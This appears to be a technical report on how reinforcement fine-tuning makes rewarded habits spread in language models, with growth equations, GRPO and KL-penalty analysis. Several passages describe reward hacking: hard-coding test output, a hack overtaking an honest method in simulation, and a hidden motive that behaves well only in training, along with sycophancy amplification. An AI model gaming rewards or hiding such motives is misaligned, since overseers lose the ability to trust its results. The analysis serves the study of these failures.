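# How reinforcement fine-tuning amplifies the behaviours it rewards in language models

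## How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training on large amounts of text. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number called a reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The changed model then writes the next batch of answers. Developers use the method to make chatbots more helpful and pleasant, and better at mathematics and programming. Because the model learns from its own output, a habit that is rewarded slightly more than the alternatives can become more common with every round, even if nobody meant to teach it.

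Suppose the developers of a chatbot want it to sound a little more playful, so they set up a reward that scores playful answers slightly higher than plain ones. When their model writes playfully, it tends to mention small mischievous creatures, for example by describing a laptop fault as a gremlin in the fan. The developers never thought about gremlins, but gremlins appear more often in playful answers than in plain ones. Answers with a gremlin therefore score slightly higher on average, and training makes them more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar real case in the models behind ChatGPT.

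### The training loop

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over responses: for a given prompt some answers are likely and others very unlikely, and generating an answer means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Training repeats these steps:

1. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset, for instance a question about why a laptop overheats.
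2. The policy generates several responses. Each of them is a rollout.
3. A scorer gives every rollout a reward.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for that prompt from each rollout's own reward. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive for better-than-average responses and negative for worse ones.
5. The program changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.
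6. The changed policy generates rollouts for the next prompts.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, puts the length of such a run at thousands or even millions of batches. The rule behind step 5 is short:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the rollout, *A* its advantage and θ the model's weights. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of *y* fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and a larger advantage moves them further. Methods that use this rule are called policy-gradient methods. One popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of rollouts.

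Suppose the policy writes eight answers about the laptop, and two of them include a gremlin. The behaviour rate, the share of responses that show the behaviour, is 25%. If each gremlin answer scores 0.74 and each plain answer scores 0.70, the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, is 0.04. The average score over all eight is 0.71, so each gremlin answer has an advantage of +0.03 and each plain answer has an advantage of −0.01. The update makes gremlin answers slightly more likely, so the policy that writes the next eight answers has a behaviour rate slightly above 25%.

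GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about +1.7 and −0.6. A gap a tenth of the size would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and other ways, and where those differences make up most of the spread, a small gap stays small. Still, the division gives more weight to prompts whose answers all score about the same. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping it in 2025 for this reason.

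The reward is usually given to a whole response, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. If a playful response containing the word "gremlin" scores well, training therefore reinforces "gremlin" as much as the words that made the response playful. Over many responses, these effects cancel out for a word that is equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring ones, but a word that is more common in high-scoring ones becomes more likely, even if the scorer would give it no credit on its own.

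### Where the scores come from

For chatbots the classic scorer is a reward model, a second language model that developers have trained to predict human choices. This is the arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model, people ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers broke the rankings up into pairs. The reward model learns to give each response a score *r* such that

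$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

On this scale, a reward gap of 0.04 predicts that people would choose the gremlin answer over the plain one 51 times in 100, a preference too small to detect from a single pair. The comparisons also reflect the biases of the people who made them. Lambert lists long answers, certain formatting habits and agreement with the user among the things that human preference data can favour even when nobody was told to favour them.

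An AI judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading answers, is a cheaper substitute. In one widely copied set of instructions, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is instructed to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Lambert says such judges tend to do worse on benchmarks for reward models than models trained specifically for scoring.

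For mathematics and code, an ordinary program can score the model's output by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made it famous. These checks usually score only the result, but the model's writing style can still change if one style appears with correct results more often than another. Developers can also combine scorers. The last stage of R1's training used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

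### Supervised fine-tuning, the reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. After its main training, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example responses token by token. They used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Most of the Tülu 3 examples were generated by other language models.

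Before reinforcement learning begins, developers usually freeze a copy of this model. The copy is the reference model, and the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from it:

$$J = \text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. To estimate it, the training program computes how probable each rollout is under the policy and under the reference model and compares the logarithms. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. The penalty is largest when the policy often produces text that would be almost impossible under the reference model, such as gibberish that happens to score well. Gremlins already appear in a quarter of the reference model's playful answers, so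 a moderate increase adds little to the penalty.

GRPO and several related methods also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion since the policy sampled it, further steps on that sample do nothing to raise it. This limits how fast the model changes. The sampling policy also changes during training, so small changes can still add up, and the KL penalty limits their total.

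### Why the process feeds on itself

Rollouts come from the policy, so the model's current behaviour determines which samples it learns from next. If a quarter of its answers contain gremlins, so do a quarter of its training samples. If an update raises the rate to 27%, then 27% of the next batch contains gremlins, and the reward gap increases the rate from there. *Training, learning and inference* (2026), a theoretical paper on neural systems, describes this return of outputs into later training as "a positive-feedback path".

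In SFT on a fixed dataset, the model's outputs can't change the training examples. If a quarter of the example answers contain gremlins, training pulls the model towards a rate of about a quarter, whether it starts above or below that. Reinforcement learning has no dataset that sets a target rate, and the final rate depends on the reward gap, the penalty and the length of the run.

In practice, the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning is one of degree. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes how two changes turn the first into the second. A developer starts by generating answers, keeping the best and running SFT on those. The first change is to draw new samples after every update, or every few updates, instead of training at length on one batch. The second is to keep the poor samples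 as well and weight each sample by how good it is, with negative weights for the bad ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a procedure that refreshes the source of the rollouts once every *S* training steps. At *S* = 1, the model always learns from its current behaviour. At larger values, it learns for a while from its behaviour some steps earlier, which delays the feedback but does not remove it. Theorists have often regarded frequent refreshing as crucial, but Wang and colleagues point out that language-model training also works with rare refreshes.

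Reinforcement fine-tuning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point. The model can only earn rewards for responses it samples, so each update works on things it already does. Lambert summarises experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning left models closer to their starting point than SFT did at the same performance on a new task, and made them forget less of what they had known. The difference came from training on the model's own samples. For the same reason, reinforcement learning can more easily make a rare habit common than produce one the model never showed.

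### Loops within a run and across generations

Everything described so far happens within one training run, so this report calls it the within-run loop. The loop needs no stored data because the policy generates new samples during training, and it ends when the run does.

A slower loop, the across-generation loop, connects one model with the next. Developers save the outputs of a finished or half-finished model, filter them, and add them to its successor's training data. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, as Lambert describes it, contains both loops. The developers took over 100,000 reasoning samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, filtered them heavily, and used them to start training a new model. That model went through a long run of reinforcement learning. Near the end, the developers sampled from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training)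 to build an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. They trained on a filtered mix, then did another round of reinforcement learning.

Each SFT stage in such a recipe uses a fixed dataset and has no loop of its own, but the dataset already contains the habits of the model that wrote it. Withdrawing a reward removes the pressure within a run, but the answers a model wrote under that reward stay in the dataset until somebody filters them out. OpenAI's account of the creature words includes this route from one model to the next. The reference model is usually the SFT model, so if a new model picks up a habit during SFT, the KL penalty in its next run measures distance from a model in which the habit is already common.

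### More often, or more extreme

The loop can increase both the frequency of a behaviour, meaning how many answers contain a gremlin, and its intensity, meaning how strange those answers are, depending on the shape of the reward. A more intense answer might have a gremlin in the fan, a second in the battery and a troll guarding the charger. If the score goes up when any creature appears, regardless of how many there are, the behaviour rate climbs and the typical gremlin answer may stay the same. If the score keeps going up with the number of creatures, the answers with the most creatures have the largest advantages. The policy shifts towards them, and answers that were once too odd to turn up among eight samples begin to appear and are rewarded too. A reward that peaks at mild playfulness would make answers more uniformly mild.

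Measurements often mix a behaviour's frequency with its intensity. The count of "gremlin" per million words rises if more answers use the word or if the same number of answers use it more. For a behaviour that comes in degrees, like flattery, even the share of answers that show it depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. If every answer becomes somewhat more flattering, more answers cross the threshold, and it looks as if a new behaviour has spread. To tell frequency from intensity, an experimenter has to count the answers that show the behaviour and separately grade how strongly they show it.

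### Amplification and reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. A model might pass a programming test by writing the expected output into its code, or get a high score from a reward model by repeating rare tokens that happen to raise it. Amplification is a broader term for the growth of any behaviour under reward, whether good, bad or unimportant.

Amplification is often the purpose of the training. Lambert has described this kind of training as bringing out valuable behaviours that the model already has, though he thinks the description fits light training better than the very large runs of recent models. If sound reasoning earns more reward than guesswork, it becomes more common by the same steps as the gremlin did. A hack can also spread this way once it has appeared in a single rollout.

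The gremlin habit is neither sound reasoning nor a hack. The laptop answer may be entirely correct and helpful, and the user may enjoy it, but the developers may never have wanted the habit. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns of a similar problem in systems that repeatedly criticise and revise a model's own output, where weak critiques may strengthen superficial patterns without improving the behaviour. Lambert observes that too much RLHF can leave a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking. Reward-model over-optimisation is a different problem, in which the training score keeps rising while a better measure of quality falls.

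Theory can predict how quickly and how much a behaviour should increase under a given update rule, but its assumptions hold only roughly in real training. Controlled experiments can show that a reward caused a change, because the experimenter varies only the reward. However, they often use models much smaller than commercial ones. Records of real systems show what happened at full scale, but they seldom isolate the cause because so much changes between releases.

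## Theory: how fast a rewarded behaviour grows within one run

A simple model with two or three competing behaviours is enough to estimate how fast a rewarded behaviour grows within one run. It covers a single prompt and sorts the answers into a few kinds, such as those with a gremlin and those without, each with a fixed average reward. It leaves out nearly everything else about a real language model, and some of these omissions change the result. But it still explains why a habit can stay almost invisible for most of a run and then take over quickly.

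### The growth equation

A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The small model does the same with whole behaviours. If behaviour *i* has the logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward, $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$, fastest. A small increase in *z*ᵢ raises *p*ᵢ by *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) times that increase and lowers every other probability *p*ⱼ by *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ times it. Adding up what these shifts do to the average reward gives

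$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage, so each behaviour's logit changes by its probability times its advantage. The probability is a factor because a behaviour that makes up 1% of the answers supplies only 1% of the samples. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a model that mixes several fixed ways of responding.

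With only two behaviours the rule becomes very simple. Let gremlin answers have the behaviour rate *p* and score *D* more than plain answers, so that *D* is the reward gap. The average reward then lies *pD* above the reward of a plain answer. Gremlin answers have an advantage of (1 − *p*)*D*, and plain answers have an advantage of −*pD*. Multiplying each advantage by its probability shows that the gremlin logit rises by *p*(1 − *p*)*D* while the plain logit falls by the same amount. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of a gremlin, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and it grows at the speed

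$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)D$$

A change in the log-odds changes the rate itself by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 D$$

Both speeds must be multiplied by the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. For the eight laptop answers, the gremlin rate was 25% and the gap was 0.04, so the advantages were +0.03 and −0.01. Without the learning rate factor, the gremlin logit rises by 0.0075 and the plain logit falls by the same amount, which adds 0.015 to the log-odds and about 0.003 to the gremlin rate.

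The rate *p* is squared in the equation for two reasons. First, a rare behaviour seldom appears among the samples, so its logit barely moves. Second, when the probability is already tiny, softmax turns any change in the logit into only a tiny change in probability. The factor (1 − *p*) is also squared for two reasons. Once most answers contain a gremlin, the average score that training compares them against has risen nearly to the gremlin score, and few plain answers remain to be replaced.

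### Why growth looks flat and then sudden

Choose the unit of time so that 2*D* times the learning rate equals 1. The time that the rate needs to climb from one value to another is then the difference between the values, at the end and at the start, of

$$2\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}$$

For a rate that starts at 0.1% and ends at 10%, this comes to about 1,000 units. The rate takes around 500 units to reach 0.2%, and is still about 0.5% after 800 and 1% after 900. A developer who checked the model every 100 units would see ten readings at or below 1%, then 10% at 1,000 units and close to 99% at 1,100.

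The reward is the same during the quiet stretch and the jump. While the behaviour is rare, the equation is close to *dp/dt* = *p*², so when the behaviour becomes twice as common, it grows four times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before it.

The same symmetry explains why growth slows near 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 900 units, the same as going from 0.1% to 1%. In this model the rate approaches 100% but never reaches it. The equations leave out the KL penalty, which can stop the rise much earlier, at a rate derived in the next section.

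The starting rate matters as much as the size of the reward gap. Doubling the gap halves the time a behaviour takes to reach a given rate. Raising the starting rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the time to reach 10% from about 1,000 units to 95. If a new model picks up a behaviour from its predecessor's outputs during SFT, that behaviour can therefore become common much sooner, even if it is still too rare for anyone to notice when reinforcement learning begins.

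### The replicator equation

Theorists often use a simpler growth law, the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how a strategy's share grows when the strategy does better than the population average. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that a policy follows this equation under natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how much the logits change. Using the natural gradient removes the factor *p*ᵢ from the movement of each logit, so a rare behaviour's logit moves as fast as a common one's. For two behaviours, the log-odds grow at the constant speed *D*.

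The table shows how long each stage of the behaviour's growth takes. The middle column uses the time unit from the worked example, and the right-hand column uses the time it takes the log-odds to grow by 1. Because the units differ, times can be compared only within a column.

| Change in behaviour rate | Ordinary gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 501 | 0.7 |
| 0.2% to 1% | 403 | 1.6 |
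| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.4 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 4.4 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 2.4 |

A replicator curve also looks flat before it rises, because an early doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is hard to see on a chart. But that doubling takes only 15% of the time needed to reach 10%, compared with 50% under the ordinary gradient. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% makes the wait about ten times longer under the ordinary gradient, but adds only 2.3 units of time under the replicator law.

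Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, use the replicator equation because its solution is a neat exponential:

$$\frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)} = \frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}\,e^{(r_i - r_j)t}$$

They describe it as an idealisation and also give the equation for ordinary gradient ascent, which for two behaviours reduces to 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²*D*. Under the ordinary gradient, when *p* is close to 1, the remaining share of plain answers shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*, so the odds of a gremlin grow linearly. Their claim that better-scoring options gain exponentially more probability under either law is therefore too strong for the ordinary gradient. Both laws end with nearly all the probability on the better-rewarded behaviour.

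### Small groups and GRPO's division

The equations so far use exact averages, but a real run samples a limited number of rollouts. With a behaviour rate of 0.1% and 16 rollouts per prompt, the chance that a group contains the behaviour is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups give training no example of the behaviour to compare with other answers. A batch of 64 such groups holds 1,024 rollouts and contains one occurrence on average, but about 36% of batches contain none. The smooth curve in the worked example is therefore an average over an uneven process, in which whole batches can pass without the behaviour before a single rollout reinforces it.

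GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make that difference large. Suppose one answer of 16 mentions a gremlin and scores *D* more than the other 15, which all score the same. The gremlin answer is 15*D*/16 above the group average, and the standard deviation is √15 *D*/16. Dividing the first by the second cancels *D* and gives the gremlin answer √15, about 3.9. Each of the other answers gets about −0.26. As with the eight laptop answers, the size of *D* doesn't matter, except that programs usually add a small constant to the divisor, which weakens the effect when *D* is extremely small.

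Without the division by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.04 would give the lone gremlin an advantage of 0.0375, so the division enlarges it about a hundredfold. A developer can't undo this by lowering the learning rate, because the factor differs from prompt to prompt. On a hard problem where half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles the advantages. On an easy problem that every rollout gets right, a tiny bonus for tone or formatting may be the only difference between the scores, and the division scales it up to a full-sized advantage. The expected push on a rare behaviour is still proportional to its rate, so there is still a wait before take-off, but the size of the gap no longer affects how long that wait lasts.

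This requires the behaviour to be the only source of reward differences in its group. A program that marks answers right or wrong and adds a small bonus can easily meet that condition, but a reward model rarely does. If differences in accuracy and other qualities give the scores a standard deviation of 0.2, the same gremlin has an expected advantage of about 0.19, and in any one group the answer containing it may score below average for unrelated reasons.

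Small groups can also halt learning altogether. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) study models that have had too much SFT and give nearly the same answer every time. For tasks where an answer either passes or fails, they calculate that with groups of eight, most groups provide no learning signal once the pass rate falls below 8.3%. At that rate, the chance that all eight answers fail is one half. A run can therefore end before a rare habit has appeared often enough to spread, even though the reward favours it.

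### When two behaviours earn the same reward

A behaviour can also grow faster than another that earns the same reward, if it starts out more common. Suppose 20% of answers mention a gremlin, 10% mention a goblin and 70% are plain. Gremlin and goblin answers earn the same reward, and plain answers earn less. Gremlins and goblins then have the same positive advantage, but the gremlin logit rises by 0.2 times that advantage and the goblin logit by only 0.1 times it, so the ratio of gremlin to goblin answers increases.

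Barzdukas and colleagues prove the general result for the exact gradient. When two behaviours share the highest reward and at least one other behaviour earns less, the initially more common of the two keeps increasing its lead. If all behaviours earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and their probabilities would not change.

The research group Geodesic gives a shorter proof. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the difference between the two logits. If the behaviours have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the common advantage *A*, this difference grows at the speed

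$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)\,A$$

*A* is positive as long as any worse behaviour has a nonzero probability, because the average reward is then below the maximum. If *p*₁ starts out larger, the ratio rises, so *p*₁ stays larger and the ratio keeps rising.

The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues is longer but allows exact calculations. They track the reciprocal quantity e^(−z) for each behaviour and find that the difference between these quantities never changes for two equally rewarded behaviours. In the example, by the time plain answers have fallen from 70% to 10%, gremlins have reached 75% and goblins 15%. When plain answers are down to 1%, gremlins are at about 92% and goblins at about 7%. The ratio of gremlins to goblins has then grown from two to one to fourteen to one. The size of the reward gap affects how long this takes but not the ratios along the way.

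Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the more common behaviour eventually takes all the probability. A short addition to their argument shows that it does in their idealised setting. Advantages weighted by probability sum to zero, so the sum of all the logits stays constant. The logits of the worse behaviours fall without limit, so at least one of the best behaviours must have a logit that rises without limit, and its e^(−z) shrinks to zero. Only the most common of the best behaviours can do this, because the constant difference between its e^(−z) and that of each less common rival keeps the rival's above zero. The process is slow, though, and a real run would stop long before it finished.

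Under the replicator equation, equally rewarded behaviours keep their initial ratio, so gremlins would end with two thirds of the answers and goblins with one third. The rich-get-richer effect therefore depends on the ordinary gradient on softmax logits, not on reward maximisation in general.

### Chance in early samples, and leads that don't last

If gremlins and goblins start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but sampling does not. Suppose each appears in 10% of answers and the group size is eight. About 26% of groups contain a gremlin and no goblin, and another 26% contain a goblin and no gremlin. A sampled update replaces a behaviour's probability with the share of answers in the group that show it, so a behaviour absent from the group keeps its logit. If the first few groups contain gremlins but no goblins, only the gremlin logit rises, and later groups are more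 likely to contain gremlins.

Geodesic simulated this with three possible actions, two equally good and one worse, using an update rule equivalent to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Twenty runs started from the same point, with the two good actions equally likely, and ended with very different mixtures of actions. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the final mixtures more alike because they kept the sampled updates closer to the exact gradient. Through this mechanism, two training runs with the same starting model, data and reward could end with different habits, and an observer could learn nothing about the reward from either habit.

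A behaviour that earns less reward can also lead for a time if it starts out more common. Geodesic's second simulation includes an honest method that works on 80% of tasks and a hack that always earns full reward. Following the exact gradient leads to the hack when the two start out equally likely, but the policy learns the honest method first when the hack starts out much rarer.

We can calculate how long such a lead lasts. Suppose that at the start 5% of answers are honest solutions, 1% are hacks and 94% are failures. The average reward is 0.05, so the honest solution has an advantage of 0.75 and the hack has one of 0.95. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives 0.0375 for the honest logit and 0.0095 for the hack logit, so the honest logit rises about four times as fast. With a learning rate of 1, honest solutions pass 50% after roughly 15 units of time and 95% after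 about 40.

Meanwhile, the hack rises to about 3% as failures disappear, then falls back to about 0.8%. It still has an advantage of roughly 0.2 over the honest solution, and from there it follows the growth equation for a rare behaviour. After about 730 units, it becomes more common than the honest solution. The model would appear honest in evaluations at both 50 and 500 units.

This agrees with the other half of the theorem by Barzdukas and colleagues, under which the exact gradient eventually moves all the probability to the best-rewarded behaviours. The starting point only determines how long that takes. Geodesic's sampled runs were less predictable. Some starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient sometimes led to the hack within the same number of steps, because the hack was sampled early by chance.

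In a third simulation, the equally rewarded options are hidden motives behind the same visible behaviour. One motive produces good work everywhere, while another produces equally good work in training but bad work on different tasks. The training curves are identical whichever motive starts out more common, but only the run that starts with more of the good motive does well on the different tasks. The mathematics is the same as for the gremlins and goblins, because two motives that lead to the same rewarded answers have the same advantage.

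### How far the model fits real training

Geodesic warns that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. Most obviously, a real model has no separate set of logits for each prompt. All prompts share the same weights, so an update on one changes the answers to others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, analyses how far this effect reaches. Before a language model chooses a token, it summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, which its last layer turns into logits. If two texts have similar lists, adjusting the last layer for one also affects the other. Tomihari measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, and found an average of about 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B.

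Tomihari splits the effect of an update into two parts, one of which depends on this similarity. Tomihari proves that this part raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the text before it, as long as the lists never point in opposing directions. If "gremlin" earns a reward in an answer about a laptop, this part also makes it more likely in an answer about a printer. The other part is more sensitive to context and can limit how far the change spreads.

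This spill-over makes the growth equation more relevant to real runs. A run may use each prompt only a few times, so a habit with a frequency of 0.1% could never become common if the model had to learn it separately for each prompt. Because the weights are shared, a rewarded occurrence on any prompt makes the habit more likely on many others. The reward gap in the equation then becomes an average over prompts, and a habit that scores badly on half of them may not grow on the rest either.

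Spill-over has also been observed in practice. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), the browsing scores of Beam, a coding model from Reflection AI, rose during a phase of reinforcement learning that included no browsing tasks. This is a gain in skill rather than a stylistic habit, and it doesn't establish the mechanism. In a controlled experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues found that rewarding a model on one set of prompts also changed the language in which it reasoned on another set.

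A real answer also has many traits at once, so the reward gap seldom stays constant. Suppose the scorer rewards playfulness, and gremlins don't affect the score. At the start, half the answers are plain, 30% are playful without a gremlin and 20% are playful with one. Gremlin answers score above average because all of them are playful. But playful answers without a gremlin earn the same reward and are more common, so the equal-reward result favours them. Gremlin answers rise to about 28% of the total by the time plain answers have fallen to 10%, then fall to about 17% by the time plain answers are down to 1%. A habit that is rewarded only because it correlates with another trait can therefore grow early in a run and shrink later, even if the scorer doesn't change.

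The rich-get-richer result depends on how a model stores its choices. If one set of weights determined whether an answer is correct and a separate set determined whether it says "gremlin" or "goblin", a reward for correctness would have no average effect on the choice of word, which would change only through sampling noise. Real networks presumably lie between this case and the one the result assumes, and Geodesic lists other ways of representing the policy among the open questions.

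Clipping and the choice of optimiser also affect how fast a behaviour grows. If clipping limits the growth of a token's probability to 20% per batch, and updates from other samples don't raise it further, the token needs at least about 25 batches to go from 0.1% to 10%. Under the growth equation, proportional growth is fastest when the rate is one third, so clipping should mostly flatten the steep part of the curve and have little effect on the long wait before it. Clipping could matter earlier with GRPO, which gives a rewarded behaviour a large advantage when only one sample in a group shows it. Many training programs also use Adam, an optimiser that departs from the ordinary gradient by rescaling each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients.

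For these reasons, the 1,000 time units cannot be converted into a number of training steps. The predicted shape of the curve and importance of the starting rate are more plausible. The section on records from real runs covers a test of the growth equation on 318 training runs.

### Is this only successful learning?

A critic could object that "amplification" is just a negative word for what reinforcement learning is supposed to do, which is to make behaviours that earn more reward more common. Where a behaviour has a real reward gap, the objection is correct as far as the mathematics goes, because the growth equation has no term for what the developers wanted.

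The objection fails for behaviours with equal rewards, because a shift between them doesn't raise the reward and so can't be explained as the policy getting better at earning it. Ahmadi and colleagues make this precise for diffusion language models, which begin with masked text and fill it in over several steps. Many different sequences of steps can lead to the same finished text, and the reward depends only on that text. They prove that shifting probability from one of these paths to another leaves the average reward unchanged as long as the finished text stays as likely as before. Yet training on sampled paths tends to concentrate probability on the ones that happened to be sampled early. They call this trajectory locking and present it as a mechanism, without claiming to prove that such a collapse must happen.

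A shift that leaves the reward unchanged can still be harmful. For example, a scorer that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward whether or not the explanation is readable. Ahmadi and colleagues also point out that a model that always takes the same approach reaches fewer distinct solutions, so drawing more samples helps less on problems where its usual approach fails.

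The early lead of a worse solution doesn't fit the objection well either. Learning does eventually succeed, in the sense of reaching the highest reward, but in the example above this took 730 units. A run that stopped at 500 would have ended on the lower-scoring behaviour because it was more common at the start.

Geodesic proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations in a language model. The experimenter uses SFT to create several versions of a model that show a trait in different shares of their answers. The trait has no effect on the reward; an example is calling software bugs goblins in the model's reasoning. All versions then go through the same reinforcement learning. If training only teaches what the reward favours, the trait should on average stay near its starting rate in each version. If more common behaviours grow at the expense of less common ones that are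 equally rewarded, the trait should become more frequent in versions that began with it in most of their answers and less frequent in versions that began with it in few.

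## Theory: where the drift ends, and what repeated rounds do

The KL penalty stops a rewarded behaviour from spreading beyond a frequency that depends on the behaviour's share in the reference model, its reward gap and the penalty coefficient β. But if developers use the finished model as the reference for another run, this limit rises. A behaviour that one run would hold below 3% of answers can then appear in most answers within five runs.

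### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any one prompt, the distribution that does this best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here *s* is the tilt strength, and *Z* is the average of e^(*sr*) over the reference model's answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, so an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero.

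To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for *r* and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J = \frac{1}{s}\left(\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

If all gremlin answers earn one reward and all plain answers earn another, *Z* cancels and the odds of a gremlin become

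$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{sD}$$

where *p* is the rate in the reference model and *D* is the reward gap. For the laptop answers, with a rate of 25% and a gap of 0.04, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 gives a final rate of 33%. A coefficient of 0.04 gives 48%, and 0.01 gives 95%.

If gremlins and goblins earn the same reward, the factor e^(*sr*) is the same for both, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. During training, the ordinary gradient favours whichever is more common, but a long enough run with a KL penalty would restore the original ratio.

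Real runs approximate this optimum. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) expect algorithms such as PPO, a policy-gradient method, to come close when a flexible enough model is trained nearly to convergence. A run that stops early can end far below the predicted rate.

The meaning of β differs between papers. In the objective above, it multiplies the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Shapira and colleagues use β for the tilt strength, so a larger β moves the policy further away. With β = 0.1, gremlins would rise from 25% to 33% under the first convention but only to 25.1% under the second.

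### A covariance determines the direction

Real gremlin answers don't all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a formula that holds for any spread of rewards. They developed it for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed, but it applies to any measurable behaviour. Let *g* be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

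$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{sr}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour have a higher average e^(*sr*) than answers without it. All the quantities on the right-hand side come from the reference model and the scorer, so in principle a developer could predict the direction of the drift before training.

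When the tilt is weak, e^(*sr*) is close to 1 + *sr*, and the behaviour rate changes by about *sp*(1 − *p*)*D*, which has the same sign as the reward gap. For the laptop answers with *s* = 10, this approximation gives a rise of 7.5 percentage points. The exact rise is 8.2 points if rewards are constant within each group. When a model almost never agrees with a false belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, and training has little agreement to amplify.

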